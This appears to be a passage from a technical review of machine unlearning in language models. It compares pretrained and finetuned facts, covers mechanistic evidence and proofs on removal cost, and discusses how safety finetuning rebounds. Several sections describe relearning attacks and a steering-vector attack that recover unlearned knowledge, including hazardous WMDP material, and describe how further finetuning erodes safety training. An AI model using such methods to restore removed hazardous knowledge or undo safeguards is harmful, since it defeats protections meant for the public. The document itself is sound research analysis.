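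Davidson and colleagues overwrote finetuned facts by changing the answers in the training sentences. The models began to give the new answers but continued to accept the old ones as correct, so the old facts weren't fully erased. By contrast, the birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught by finetuning seemed to disappear after training on false dates. The two studies used different facts and different tests, and running Deeb and Roger's retraining test on Davidson and colleagues' models would help explain the difference.

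The effect of recency is harder to judge. Under the decay rule, the rate of loss per step is proportional to 1/t, so the model loses a fact fastest just after learning it. If a is again 0.20 and an unlearning run lasts 300 steps, a fact that the model last saw 10 steps before the run would lose 0.20 · log₁₀(310/10), or 30% of its peak gain, from ordinary interference alone. A fact last seen 10,000 steps before the run would lose 0.3%. Finetuned facts would then be easier to remove partly because the model saw them recently and is still losing them quickly.

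This extrapolates a rule from pretraining to a very different kind of training, and the experiment with four finetuning stages described earlier suggests the opposite, at least for refusals.

A fairly small experiment could test recency and selection together. Researchers would teach a model invented birthdays, continue training on other text for different lengths of time, keep only the birthdays the model still knows, and then apply unlearning and the retraining test. A recovery rate that rises with the delay would mean that recency, selection or both explain much of the gap between pretrained and finetuned facts, while a constant rate would mean that neither does. The other text would have to be about people and dates, because Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that unrelated text might not affect the model's memory of the birthdays, however long the training lasts.

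## Where facts are stored and what unlearning changes inside the model

The experiments described so far mostly tested claims about redundancy and entanglement inside a model by training it and scoring its answers. Researchers can also examine the internals directly by tracing how a network produces a fact, switching off parts of the network, and comparing its activations before and after unlearning. This work gives good evidence that pretrained facts are stored redundantly and that unlearning often blocks a fact without removing it. There is much less evidence that finetuned facts differ in either respect.

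### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector:

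hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector that enters layer l, aₗ is the output of attention and fₗ is the output of the feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose the text is "The World Health Organization was founded in". According to the earlier research that Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) summarise in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, recall goes roughly like this:

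1. In the early and middle layers, the model adds information about the organisation to the vectors at its name. Researchers call this enrichment.
2. Attention carries the relevant information forward to the last position, the word "in".
3. In the middle and late layers, the model turns the vector at that position into a prediction, here "1948".

Researchers have several ways to find the places that matter. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer, that express a given fact. Causal tracing tests whole vectors instead. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a version with three runs. They gave the model a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") and recorded all its vectors, then did the same with a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France").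 Finally they ran the false statement again, but replaced a single vector with the one from the true statement, and measured

M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A high M means that the vector at that layer and position carries information that decides the answer. The vectors that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token.

Causal tracing finds where information passes through a model, which may not be where the weights store it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Google Research and UNC Chapel Hill, 2023) tested this by editing different layers to change facts. Edits worked in layers other than those causal tracing identified, and the tracing results did not help predict which layer was best for overwriting an old fact with a new one. Causal tracing is therefore a poor guide to which layers an unlearning method should target.

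### Several components can supply the same answer

Edits can work in unexpected places partly because a transformer has more than one way to reach an answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) switched off one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might make it robust to this kind of damage.

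Such backups could protect a fact from unlearning. The size of a component's gradient depends on how much the component affects the answer, and a backup affects it little while the main route works. Unlearning could therefore weaken the main route and stop before it has changed the backup much. But as the main route weakens, the backup affects the answer more, so further training can change it too.

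Models can also recall finetuned facts by more than one route. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) finetuned four models on 1,000 invented films with real actors, using five article-style texts and five question-answer pairs for each film. They then ran the pretrained model with the finetuned weights swapped in only at chosen token positions. Swapping them in at the first actor's name tests enrichment, while doing so at the last token tests whether the model can look up the second actor there without any enrichment from finetuning.

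Swapping in the finetuned weights at both of these places nearly restored the finetuned model's accuracy, and swapping them in everywhere else left accuracy near zero. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. In some models and for some sentences, either place alone was enough for good accuracy. The look-up at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

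So a fact learned in finetuning can also have a spare route. However, these models were trained on ten texts about each film, whereas TOFU has one question-answer pair per fact. Nief and colleagues didn't vary the number of texts, so it is unclear whether a fact learned from a single text also has two routes.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also hold a fact indirectly, through other facts that imply it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of Mount Fuji. If a model no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anybody can infer that it is a volcano.

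They measured this with 200 facts in each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts, chosen with the help of a public knowledge base, and kept the ones it still confirmed with reasonable confidence. These had to form chains of at most three steps from the subject of the target fact to its object. A stronger model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how certainly the surviving facts implied the target. The score for a method is the average relative fall in this rating:

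score = average of (r_before − r_after) / r_before

A score of 1 means the target can no longer be inferred. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the score using only the model's direct knowledge of the target.

Taking the related facts into account lowered the score in all 40 runs, and by at least 20% in most of them. These percentages overstate the problem, because unlearning had hardly worked in many of the runs. A fall from 0.027 to 0.007, for example, is a 74% drop but is weak evidence of redundancy. In the 12 runs where the direct score was above 0.6, the drop ranged from 2% to 31%. In 10 of these 12, the model also changed its answers to more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts that it was supposed to keep. Unlearning that preserves neighbouring facts tends to preserve the supporting chains too.

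Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, deliberately tried to cut the chains, using facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings can get it back from the fact that Arthur is the father of both. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains in each of two models and found about 28 chains per fact in Gemma 4 31B and 32 in Qwen 3.5 27B, more than an average fact would have.

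Forgetting every supporting fact is costly, so they also looked for the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain:

C* = the set C with the smallest Σ c(t) over t in C, such that C contains at least one fact from every chain

The penalty c(t) for removing fact t is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts that the model holds weakly. In the table's results for gradient ascent, the first number measures how far unlearning weakened the chains, and the second is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

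| Model | Facts targeted | Chains weakened | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Target only | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | Target and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Target and cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Gemma | Target only | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Target and cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Gemma's perfect score came from a broken model, which also scored zero on a reasoning test. Qwen's 0.80 is more informative because the researchers targeted only the fact itself. Unlearning that fact evidently affected the facts around it, and a chain breaks when any of its links does, so thirty chains protect a fact less than one might expect. Entanglement makes removal more damaging, but it also weakens the facts the model could use to rebuild the target.

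Deeb and Roger could recover real dates but not invented birthdays, perhaps partly because a model can infer some real dates from other facts it knows, even though the dates were independent of one another. For example, a model that has lost the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain might still infer it from the year Franco died, since Juan Carlos succeeded him within days. A model has no related facts from which to infer a random birthday. This difference probably explains little of the gap, though, because a model that answers a multiple-choice question immediately has little room to reason through several steps.

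### What finetuning writes

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that finetuning rarely alters the abilities a model has from pretraining. It usually adds a minimal transformation, which they call a "wrapper", on top of those abilities, so the abilities only seem to have changed. When they finetuned the model further on a task that needed a wrapped ability, it came back after a few training steps.

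This would explain both sides of Deeb and Roger's result. Unlearning is a kind of finetuning, so unlearning a pretrained fact may only add a wrapper that hides the fact, which a little more finetuning removes. Unlearning a finetuned fact may instead undo the small change that finetuning made. But Jain and colleagues studied abilities rather than facts, and finetuning can't teach a model a random birthday just by adding a wrapper around existing knowledge. It has to store something new, because the pretrained model has no information about the birthday.

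How much new information finetuning has to store depends on what the pretrained model already knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) finetuned models on the codes that a medical catalogue assigns to its terms. The best predictor of how quickly a model learned a code was latent knowledge, meaning that the pretrained model held the right code but didn't reliably give it as its most likely answer. For such facts, finetuning mostly makes existing knowledge easier to reach.

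Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, proved that finetuning a simplified transformer can turn the question format into a trigger for relations learned in pretraining, so that the model also answers questions about facts that were not in the finetuning data. For this to happen, the finetuning data must cover enough of the relations and wordings through which pretraining encoded the facts. Although Xu and Chen didn't study unlearning, something similar could happen in the retraining test, where training on some dates restores others that involve the same relation.

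The film experiments give some idea of where a model stores entirely new facts. Nief and colleagues separated learning the facts from learning the task by training a second model on texts of the same form that lacked the tested pairings of actors. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of what the model needed to look up a specific fact at the last token was in the last quarter of the layers, in the feed-forward networks and the matrix that processes attention's output.

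Finetuning seems to leave older facts where they were. Du and colleagues traced facts in Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, the finetuning that turns a base model into an assistant. The maps of important layers and positions in the two models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked when moved into the post-trained model, but vectors moved the other way often failed, so post-training had added new representations without breaking the old ones.

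The correlations probably overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which makes two maps look more alike. Even then, individual locations differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the facts were also general knowledge that both models had from pretraining. One test set came from the finetuning data, but it contained only 55 pairs of statements, and some of those facts may not have been new to the model.

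If finetuning makes a small change, there is a simple reason why that change should be easier to reverse while it is recent. Take one training step of size η on a fact with loss L, followed by one step of gradient ascent:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ + η∇L(θ₁) ≈ θ₀ − η²H∇L(θ₀)

A gradient ascent step taken immediately after a training step on the same data almost cancels it, leaving a tiny error proportional to η², where η is the learning rate. If other training moves the weights by D between the two steps, the ascent step leaves an additional error of about ηHD, because the gradient has changed. H is the curvature of the loss, which determines how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. After most of a pretraining run, D is so large that even this approximation fails, and gradient ascent has little chance of retracing the original steps.

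This calculation simplifies real unlearning. A finetuned model gives the trained answers probabilities close to 1, so its gradient on them starts out close to zero and gradient ascent can't simply reverse the training steps. The calculation also predicts that the latest material is the easiest to unlearn, but the opposite happened to refusals in the experiment with four finetuning stages. It also leaves out the amount of data used in each stage, which is central to the idea of elasticity, a model's tendency to return towards its pretrained state.

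### Which layers unlearning changes

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods on models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The unlearned models still held the target facts in their middle layers while processing a question, and they could still recall reworded versions of the answers. The methods had apparently disrupted a step that comes after the model retrieves the fact.

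The researchers therefore proposed a method that first adds noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model can't retrieve the fact. It then trains the model to assign lower probability to the answers that the noise made less likely. This improved forgetting, including for reworded questions.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into four more languages, finetuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on it, and made the models unlearn two authors at a time. They compared the vectors for the same question before and after unlearning. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late layers. Some change also appeared earlier, because in a second analysis the models before and after unlearning were already distinguishable at layer 10 for questions in Chinese.

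To test whether the facts were still there, the researchers unlearned a different set of authors in a copy of the model and recorded how the vectors shifted on average. They normalised this shift to get a direction g for each layer, and subtracted it from the vectors of the original unlearned model as it answered questions:

h → h − α‖h‖g

Here α sets the strength. The attack restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, without retraining. The direction came from other authors, so it can't have contained the answers, and random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. Xiang and colleagues chose α to recover as much as possible on the same questions they used for testing, so these figures are upper estimates of what the attack recovers.

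This counts against the view that finetuned facts disappear, because every fact in the experiment came from finetuning. The method may be part of the explanation, since the main runs trained the models to prefer "I don't know", and refusal training tends to leave facts in place. But the researchers saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO. In contrast, the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's experiment stayed lost after gradient difference. The two experiments differ in the facts, the number of targets, the strength of unlearning and the attack. Running both attacks on the same models would show which of these differences matters.

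The results across languages also point to suppression. A model finetuned in Turkish could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, from 99. Unlearning can spread between languages even though it mostly changes late layers, where a model prepares its output in a particular language. A late change that suppresses answers in every language would fit both observations, and the direction g, which Xiang and colleagues calculated from English questions alone, recovered some knowledge in all five languages.

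### A shared inhibitor

If unlearning adds one mechanism that suppresses all its targets, removing that mechanism for some of them should also restore the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* to explain Deeb and Roger's results, and called the mechanism an inhibitor. Palit and colleagues found that new facts can push many old ones in a common direction, which suggests one form the inhibitor could take.

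The hypothesis makes a prediction. If unlearning could build separate inhibitors for different groups of facts, retraining on one group should no longer bring back the others. Layered unlearning tries to arrange this by dividing the forget set into groups F₁ to F_k and running unlearning in k stages. At stage i,

θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁; forget F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fᵢ; retain R ∪ Fᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ F_k)

With three groups A, B and C, the model first forgets A while keeping B and C, so it needs an inhibitor that works only on A. It then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three. Retraining on C should remove the inhibitor from the final stage but leave the one that covers only A.

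In a toy problem, a simple classifier had to forget clusters of points. Retraining on B after ordinary unlearning raised accuracy on A from 0.02 to 0.93. After layered unlearning, accuracy on A reached only 0.30. The researchers then tested unlearning with RMU on Zephyr 7B, using the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. The table shows accuracy on the held-out group after retraining on another group with multiple-choice questions or ordinary text. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

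| Retrained on | Tested on | Questions: ordinary | Questions: layered | Text: ordinary | Text: layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| C | A | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C | B | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| A | B | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| A | C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| B | C | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

As the hypothesis predicts, retraining on a later group recovered less of an earlier one, while retraining on an earlier group recovered the later ones as well as ever. With a simplified version of NPO, layering reduced recovery from multiple-choice questions in all six directions.

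The pattern may also have arisen because group A goes through unlearning three times and group C only once, so the model suppressed A more strongly. Qian and colleagues reply that ordinary unlearning doesn't reach the same result however long it runs. Retraining on text brought back much of what layering had protected, so the separate inhibitors, if they exist, aren't very robust.

In a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sequences, the researchers found that the attention weights were responsible for most of the resistance to retraining. When they moved these weights from the layered model into the ordinarily unlearned one, that model became almost as hard to retrain as the layered model. Nobody has yet identified an inhibitor in Zephyr's weights.

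The WMDP facts came from pretraining, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why finetuned birthdays should behave differently. Gradient-based unlearning may make whichever change lowers its loss fastest. For a recently finetuned fact, that may be to reverse the weight changes from finetuning, and for an old fact it may be to build an inhibitor. The layer stress test fits this idea, since unlearning hid the birthdays instead of removing them when it couldn't change the layers that held them.

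### Pathways that make some facts hard to unlearn

Facts differ in difficulty even when a model learns them in the same finetuning run. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, asked whether a model's internals reveal the hard ones in advance. They worked with circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between components that matter most for a particular answer. To find it, they estimated how much the answer would change if they disturbed the connection from component u to component v:

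importance = Δa_u · ∂m/∂a_v

Here Δa_u is the change in the output of u, and the derivative measures how strongly the input to v affects the answer score m. They used a refined version that averages the derivative over a range of inputs.

They first ran unlearning on TOFU and searched for facts that consistently gave way and facts that consistently resisted. The circuits of these two groups served as reference points. For any other fact, they calculated the similarity of its circuit to the easy reference, s_E, and to the hard one, s_H. The difficulty score is

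CUD = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

A fact with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4 scores 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which puts it towards the easy end.

The difficulty score predicted how well unlearning worked. Efficacy, measured as 100 minus the percentage overlap with the reference answers, averaged 57.8 across four methods on the standard TOFU forget set, 43.7 on a set with high difficulty scores and 61.1 on one with low scores. With NPO, it fell from 54.0 on the standard set to 35.7 on the hard one. Unlearning the hard set also did slightly more damage to other knowledge.

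Easy facts relied on a small number of heavily used connections, mostly between feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers. Hard facts used longer and more scattered pathways, with more connections in the late layers, some leading directly to the output. Cheng and colleagues interpret the scattered pathways as a sign of redundant and entangled storage. That is plausible, but they inferred the redundancy without testing whether another pathway could take over when one was switched off.

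The results are also hard to reconcile with the finding that unlearning mostly changes late layers, since one might then expect facts that depend on those layers to be the easiest to suppress. Alternatively, some of the facts that were hard to unlearn may be easy to guess. The word "genre" appeared more often in the hard group than in the easy one, and a model that retains information about an author's background may produce the right genre without retaining the genre itself.

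The model learned all these facts in finetuning, from one question-answer pair each, so the differences in how hard they are to remove can't come from the stage of training. Repetition probably explains little of the variation either, although several questions about one author can overlap. Cheng and colleagues didn't apply the score to pretrained facts, but if those facts had the scattered kind of circuit more often, that would support the redundancy explanation.

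### Measuring redundancy in comparable facts

None of these studies measured redundancy for both pretrained and finetuned versions of comparable facts. *The Hydra Effect* and the two studies of supporting facts covered only pretrained knowledge, and the film experiments covered only finetuned knowledge. Pretrained facts likely have more backups than finetuned ones, but this is still an inference.

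The *Hubble* models would allow a direct measurement. Researchers would again finetune the standard model on the inserted facts, this time until it recalls them as well as the model that saw them in pretraining. They would then switch off components in each model, first one at a time and later in combination, and record how many must be off before the model loses a given fact. Since the facts and their connections to other knowledge would be the same in both models, any difference in this number would have to come from how and when the models learned them. Swapping weights between the two models, as in the film experiments, would probably not work, because separately pretrained models can have very different weights even when they know much the same things.

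## Mathematical arguments about the cost of removal

If pretrained facts are entangled with other knowledge, or rest on far more data, it might be possible to prove that removing them must have some downside. Several papers contain relevant proofs, but these rely on simplified models or strong assumptions. How well they apply to real language models depends mostly on how realistic the models and assumptions are.

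### Going back to the old weights

Chew and colleagues compare the retention cost of unlearning finetuned and pretrained knowledge. Let θ₀ be the weights of the pretrained model. The score s_T(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ knows the target facts, and s_H(θ) measures how well it knows held-out facts that it should keep. Both could be average log-probabilities of the right answers. Forgetting succeeds if s_T drops to a threshold τ or below, and a method that ends at weights θᵤ has the retention cost

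cost = s_H(θ₀) − s_H(θᵤ)

Finetuning moved the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, so subtracting Δ restores the original weights. The model at θ₀ had not yet learned the finetuned facts, so it meets the threshold, and the cost of removing them is s_H(θ₀) − s_H(θ₀) = 0.

This is correct, but someone has to have the old weights, and a developer who has them can use them without any unlearning method. The formula also measures the cost against the pretrained model instead of the finetuned one. Restoring a model to its state before TOFU removes what it learned about all 200 authors, although the largest forget set covers only 20. The formula doesn't count the other 180 as a loss, because the pretrained model didn't know them either. Measured against the finetuned model, the cost is zero only if finetuning taught the model nothing else worth keeping.

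The proof also shows only that an efficient solution exists, not that an unlearning method will find it. Gradient ascent is not given θ₀, and nothing in its loss makes it stop there.

*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) turns the idea into a method with a formal guarantee. The developer saves a checkpoint from shortly before the end of training. When a deletion request arrives, training restarts from the checkpoint without the unwanted data. If nobody saved a checkpoint, the method reconstructs one by solving the training steps backwards:

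θₜ = θₜ₊₁ + η∇f(θₜ)

Here f is the loss on the whole training set and η is the learning rate. The equation uses the gradient at the earlier, unknown weights θₜ, whereas gradient ascent would use the gradient at the known weights θₜ₊₁. Each step back therefore requires solving a small optimisation problem. It also requires all the training data, which is feasible for a few thousand question-answer pairs but not for trillions of tokens.

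Access to older weights doesn't help every method. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) applied standard unlearning methods to models from before the TOFU finetuning, then added the resulting weight changes to a finetuned Llama 3.2 1B. This typically worked worse than unlearning the finetuned model directly, probably because the earlier models had never seen TOFU's fictional authors, so the weight changes carried little information about them. The paper's own method for using earlier checkpoints did better.

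The same argument applies to pretraining, since a checkpoint from before the model first saw a fact doesn't contain that fact. For a famous date, such a checkpoint would come from so early in pretraining that the model would know almost nothing else. But if a fact appeared only in the last thousandth of pretraining, going back to a checkpoint from before then would remove little other knowledge. Finetuned facts are easier to remove this way because the model has learned little else since, and they would lose this advantage if a long and useful finetuning run followed.

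### A minimum cost for pretrained knowledge

No earlier set of weights is available in the second half of the proposition. The model knows the target facts at θ₀, and unlearning has to lower s_T by at least γ = s_T(θ₀) − τ. Chew and colleagues make three assumptions about the weights in some region around θ₀:

- The target score changes by at most K per unit of distance: |s_T(θ) − s_T(θ′)| ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖.
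- The pretrained model is nearly as good as it can be on the held-out facts, so the gradient of s_H at θ₀ has a length of at most ε₀.
- Every move away from θ₀ carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance: s_H(θ₀ + δ) ≤ s_H(θ₀) + ∇s_H(θ₀)·δ − (μ/2)‖δ‖².

Lowering the target score by γ then requires a move of length r ≥ γ/K. A move of length r can improve the held-out score by at most ε₀r and incurs a penalty of at least (μ/2)r², so

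cost ≥ (μ/2)r² − ε₀r

If ε₀ < μγ/(2K), the right-hand side is positive and increases with r over the allowed range. The smallest allowed distance, r = γ/K, therefore gives the lower bound:

cost ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

The invented values K = 2, μ = 4 and ε₀ = 0.1 illustrate the bound. Lowering the target score by 0.5 requires a move of at least 0.25, so the cost is at least 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.10. Lowering it by 1 requires a move of at least 0.5, so the cost is at least 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Doubling the reduction therefore multiplies the minimum cost by 4.5. The bound is positive only when the reduction γ is greater than 0.1.

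These numbers depend heavily on the constants, for which the proof gives no values. If K were 10 instead of 2, the minimum cost at γ = 1 would drop from 0.45 to 0.01. With a large K, a tiny change in the weights might be enough to remove the target.

The quadratic penalty is the assumption that matters most. It applies to every direction in which the weights could move, but *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* points out that large networks have many directions that hardly affect their predictions. A single direction that lowers the target score without changing the held-out score would break the bound. Because the penalty assumes a very strong form of entanglement, the proposition can't serve as evidence that pretrained facts are entangled. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong and that their result depends on it.

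Finetuning also moves the model away from θ₀, so under these assumptions it must lower the held-out score if it stays within the region and covers a distance of more than 2ε₀/μ (0.05 in the example). Restoring the old weights would then improve the score rather than just leave it unchanged. The assumptions also can't hold around both the pretrained and the finetuned model, because each would have to score higher than the other. The contrast between the two kinds of knowledge comes partly from the choice to put the pretrained model at the peak. If a finetuned model were at the peak for everything its developer wants to keep, the same lower bound would apply to finetuned facts.

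Chew and colleagues' own measurements cast some doubt on whether the pretrained model is near a peak. On text-only fill-in questions, gradient difference cut LLaVA's accuracy on the targets from 70.9% to zero, while raising its accuracy from 65.8% to 87.5% on held-out questions about things to keep. The model clearly had room to improve on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, although accuracy isn't log-probability and some of the gain may come from practice with the question format.

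### Elasticity and the amount of data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a different reason for the gap, which is elasticity, the tendency of a model to return towards its pretrained state. The paper derives this tendency from the amount of data used to train each kind of behaviour.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on a token that the model gives a probability of p, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses text into fewer bits. Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree in which every response is a path of zeros and ones, and each branch has a weight equal to the share of responses that follow it. A model of limited size captures only the top layers of the tree. If it trains on several datasets together, it learns their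 average, weighted by size:

p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is a large dataset such as the pretraining corpus, D₂ is a much smaller one such as the data for safety training, and D₃ is a small amount of further data. Write k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let c₁ and c₂ be the average code lengths for D₁ and D₂, so that a higher value means a worse fit. The theorem concerns what happens as D₃ grows, when k is large and l is small:

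dc₂/dl = Θ(k · dc₁/dl)

The symbol Θ means the two sides have the same order of magnitude. According to the theorem, both fits get worse, and the fit to the smaller dataset gets worse about k times as fast. With the earlier estimate for TOFU, k would be around a million.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches both with the same force, F = k₁Δl₁ = k₂Δl₂, so the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and the change in the model's fit to that dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches.

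The factor of k is right, but both fits can't get worse. Before D₃ arrives, the average tree is the best possible compromise between the other two datasets, which means that it minimises k·c₁ + c₂. Near a minimum, a small change has no first-order effect, so

k · dc₁/dl + dc₂/dl = 0

If one fit gets worse, the other has to improve. This holds as long as D₁ and D₂ give some weight to every branch that appears in D₃, which the theorem's assumptions guarantee. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because it drops a term at least as large as the result. The paper also describes a lower normalised compression rate as better, although its formula for that rate gives higher values when compression improves.

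A small example illustrates the part of the theorem that still holds. Suppose 50% of the answers in D₁ are safe, compared with 90% in D₂ and 10% in D₃, and D₁ is 100 times as large as D₂. Without D₃, the combined model gives safe answers 50.40% of the time. Adding a D₃ one tenth the size of D₂ lowers this to 50.36%. The loss on D₂ rises by about 0.0006 nats, and the loss on D₁ falls by about a hundredth of that. If D₃ had contained only safe answers, the loss would have fallen on D₂ and risen on D₁.

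The theory supports the claim that new data change the fit to a small dataset far more than the fit to a large one. The theorem doesn't show that further training always pulls a model back towards pretraining, because the direction of the change depends on what the new data contain. In an exact calculation for three unrelated datasets, the case the proof covers, the fit to the smaller dataset even improves slightly.

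The example also shows that the theory differs greatly from ordinary training. A model that had just finished safety finetuning would give safe answers close to 90% of the time, not 50.4%. The theory treats all the data as mixed together, with no first or last stage, so it can describe only the effect of the amount of data.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model moves away from its pretrained state less easily than it moves back. They finetuned three Llama models on one third of a dataset at a time and saved the weights after each third. Then they trained each saved model on answers written by another and compared the training loss in the two directions. For Llama 3 8B on a general instruction dataset, moving back from the third model to the second gave a loss of 0.227, while moving forward from the second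 to the third gave 0.323.

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. But in nine comparisons the difference was less than 5%, and in the closest case the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. A lower backward loss could also have other causes. The later model passed through the earlier model's state during training, and it may be easier to return to any recent state, pretrained or not. The two directions also use different texts, and one may be easier to predict.

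The second prediction, rebound, is that the further finetuning moves a model from its pretrained state, the faster the model falls back when training reverses. Ji and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples in the first round began the second with higher scores but lost them faster. After the initial drop, the decline slowed, which the researchers attribute to resistance near the pretrained state.

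They also varied the model size and the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, larger ones had a steeper initial drop and a slower decline afterwards. The same pattern appeared with more pretraining in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and in an earlier series from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion.

The TinyLlama result is the most direct support for an effect of data volume, because the architecture stays the same. But k increases by only 50% between 2.0 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and a model with more pretraining may simply learn faster from any new examples. When the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones, they saw rebound again. This is consistent with a pull towards a neutral pretrained state, but also with a model that quickly learns whatever it was last trained on.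 A useful control would be to train the pretrained model directly on the negative examples and measure how fast it moves away from its starting point.

None of these experiments tested factual knowledge. If the idea carries over to facts, it could explain both halves of Deeb and Roger's result. Unlearning a real date moves the model away from its pretrained state, so a little retraining lets it return. The pretrained model had not learned the invented birthdays, so unlearning one moves the model towards its pretrained state, and a tendency to return to that state would not restore the birthday.

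### What else affects the return

Later work suggests that the amount of data is only one of several influences on how quickly finetuning wears off. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide the effect of a training step into a driving force, which depends on the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest case, with a one-token answer, the rebound force is

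rebound = −P₊ · Σᵢ aᵢ² + P₋ · Σⱼ bⱼ²

P₊ and P₋ are the model's probabilities of giving a desired or undesired answer, and aᵢ and bⱼ describe how each probability is divided among the answers in its group. A negative rebound force pushes the model away from the desired answers. Suppose P₊ is 0.9 and the undesired answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If the model has only one desired answer, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ones, the force is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The effect of finetuning on one fixed refusal should therefore wear off much faster than that of finetuning on varied refusals, even with the same number of examples.

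The experiments agreed with this prediction. Huang and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on safety data with four levels of variety, from a fixed template to many styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on less varied data lost their safety faster during a second round of finetuning, even when that round had nothing to do with safety. TOFU's question-answer pairs have a uniform style, which may be another reason knowledge from TOFU is easy to dislodge, though the researchers didn't test factual knowledge.

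*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It concludes that examples with large gradients, where the model's predictions are far from the training targets, do the most to bring back pretrained behaviour. If so, the number of new examples is again not enough to predict how much a model will change.

Huang and colleagues also found that reversing a finetuning run doesn't restore the old model. They trained models on one kind of behaviour, reversed that behaviour until the score matched the starting point, then repeated the first training. The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models learned the second time. The reversed models also still gave the texts from the first round a higher probability than the base model did. In one set of safety runs, the average log-probability per token was −1.37 in the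 base model and between −1.14 and −1.04 in the reversed models. It was highest after the longest first round.

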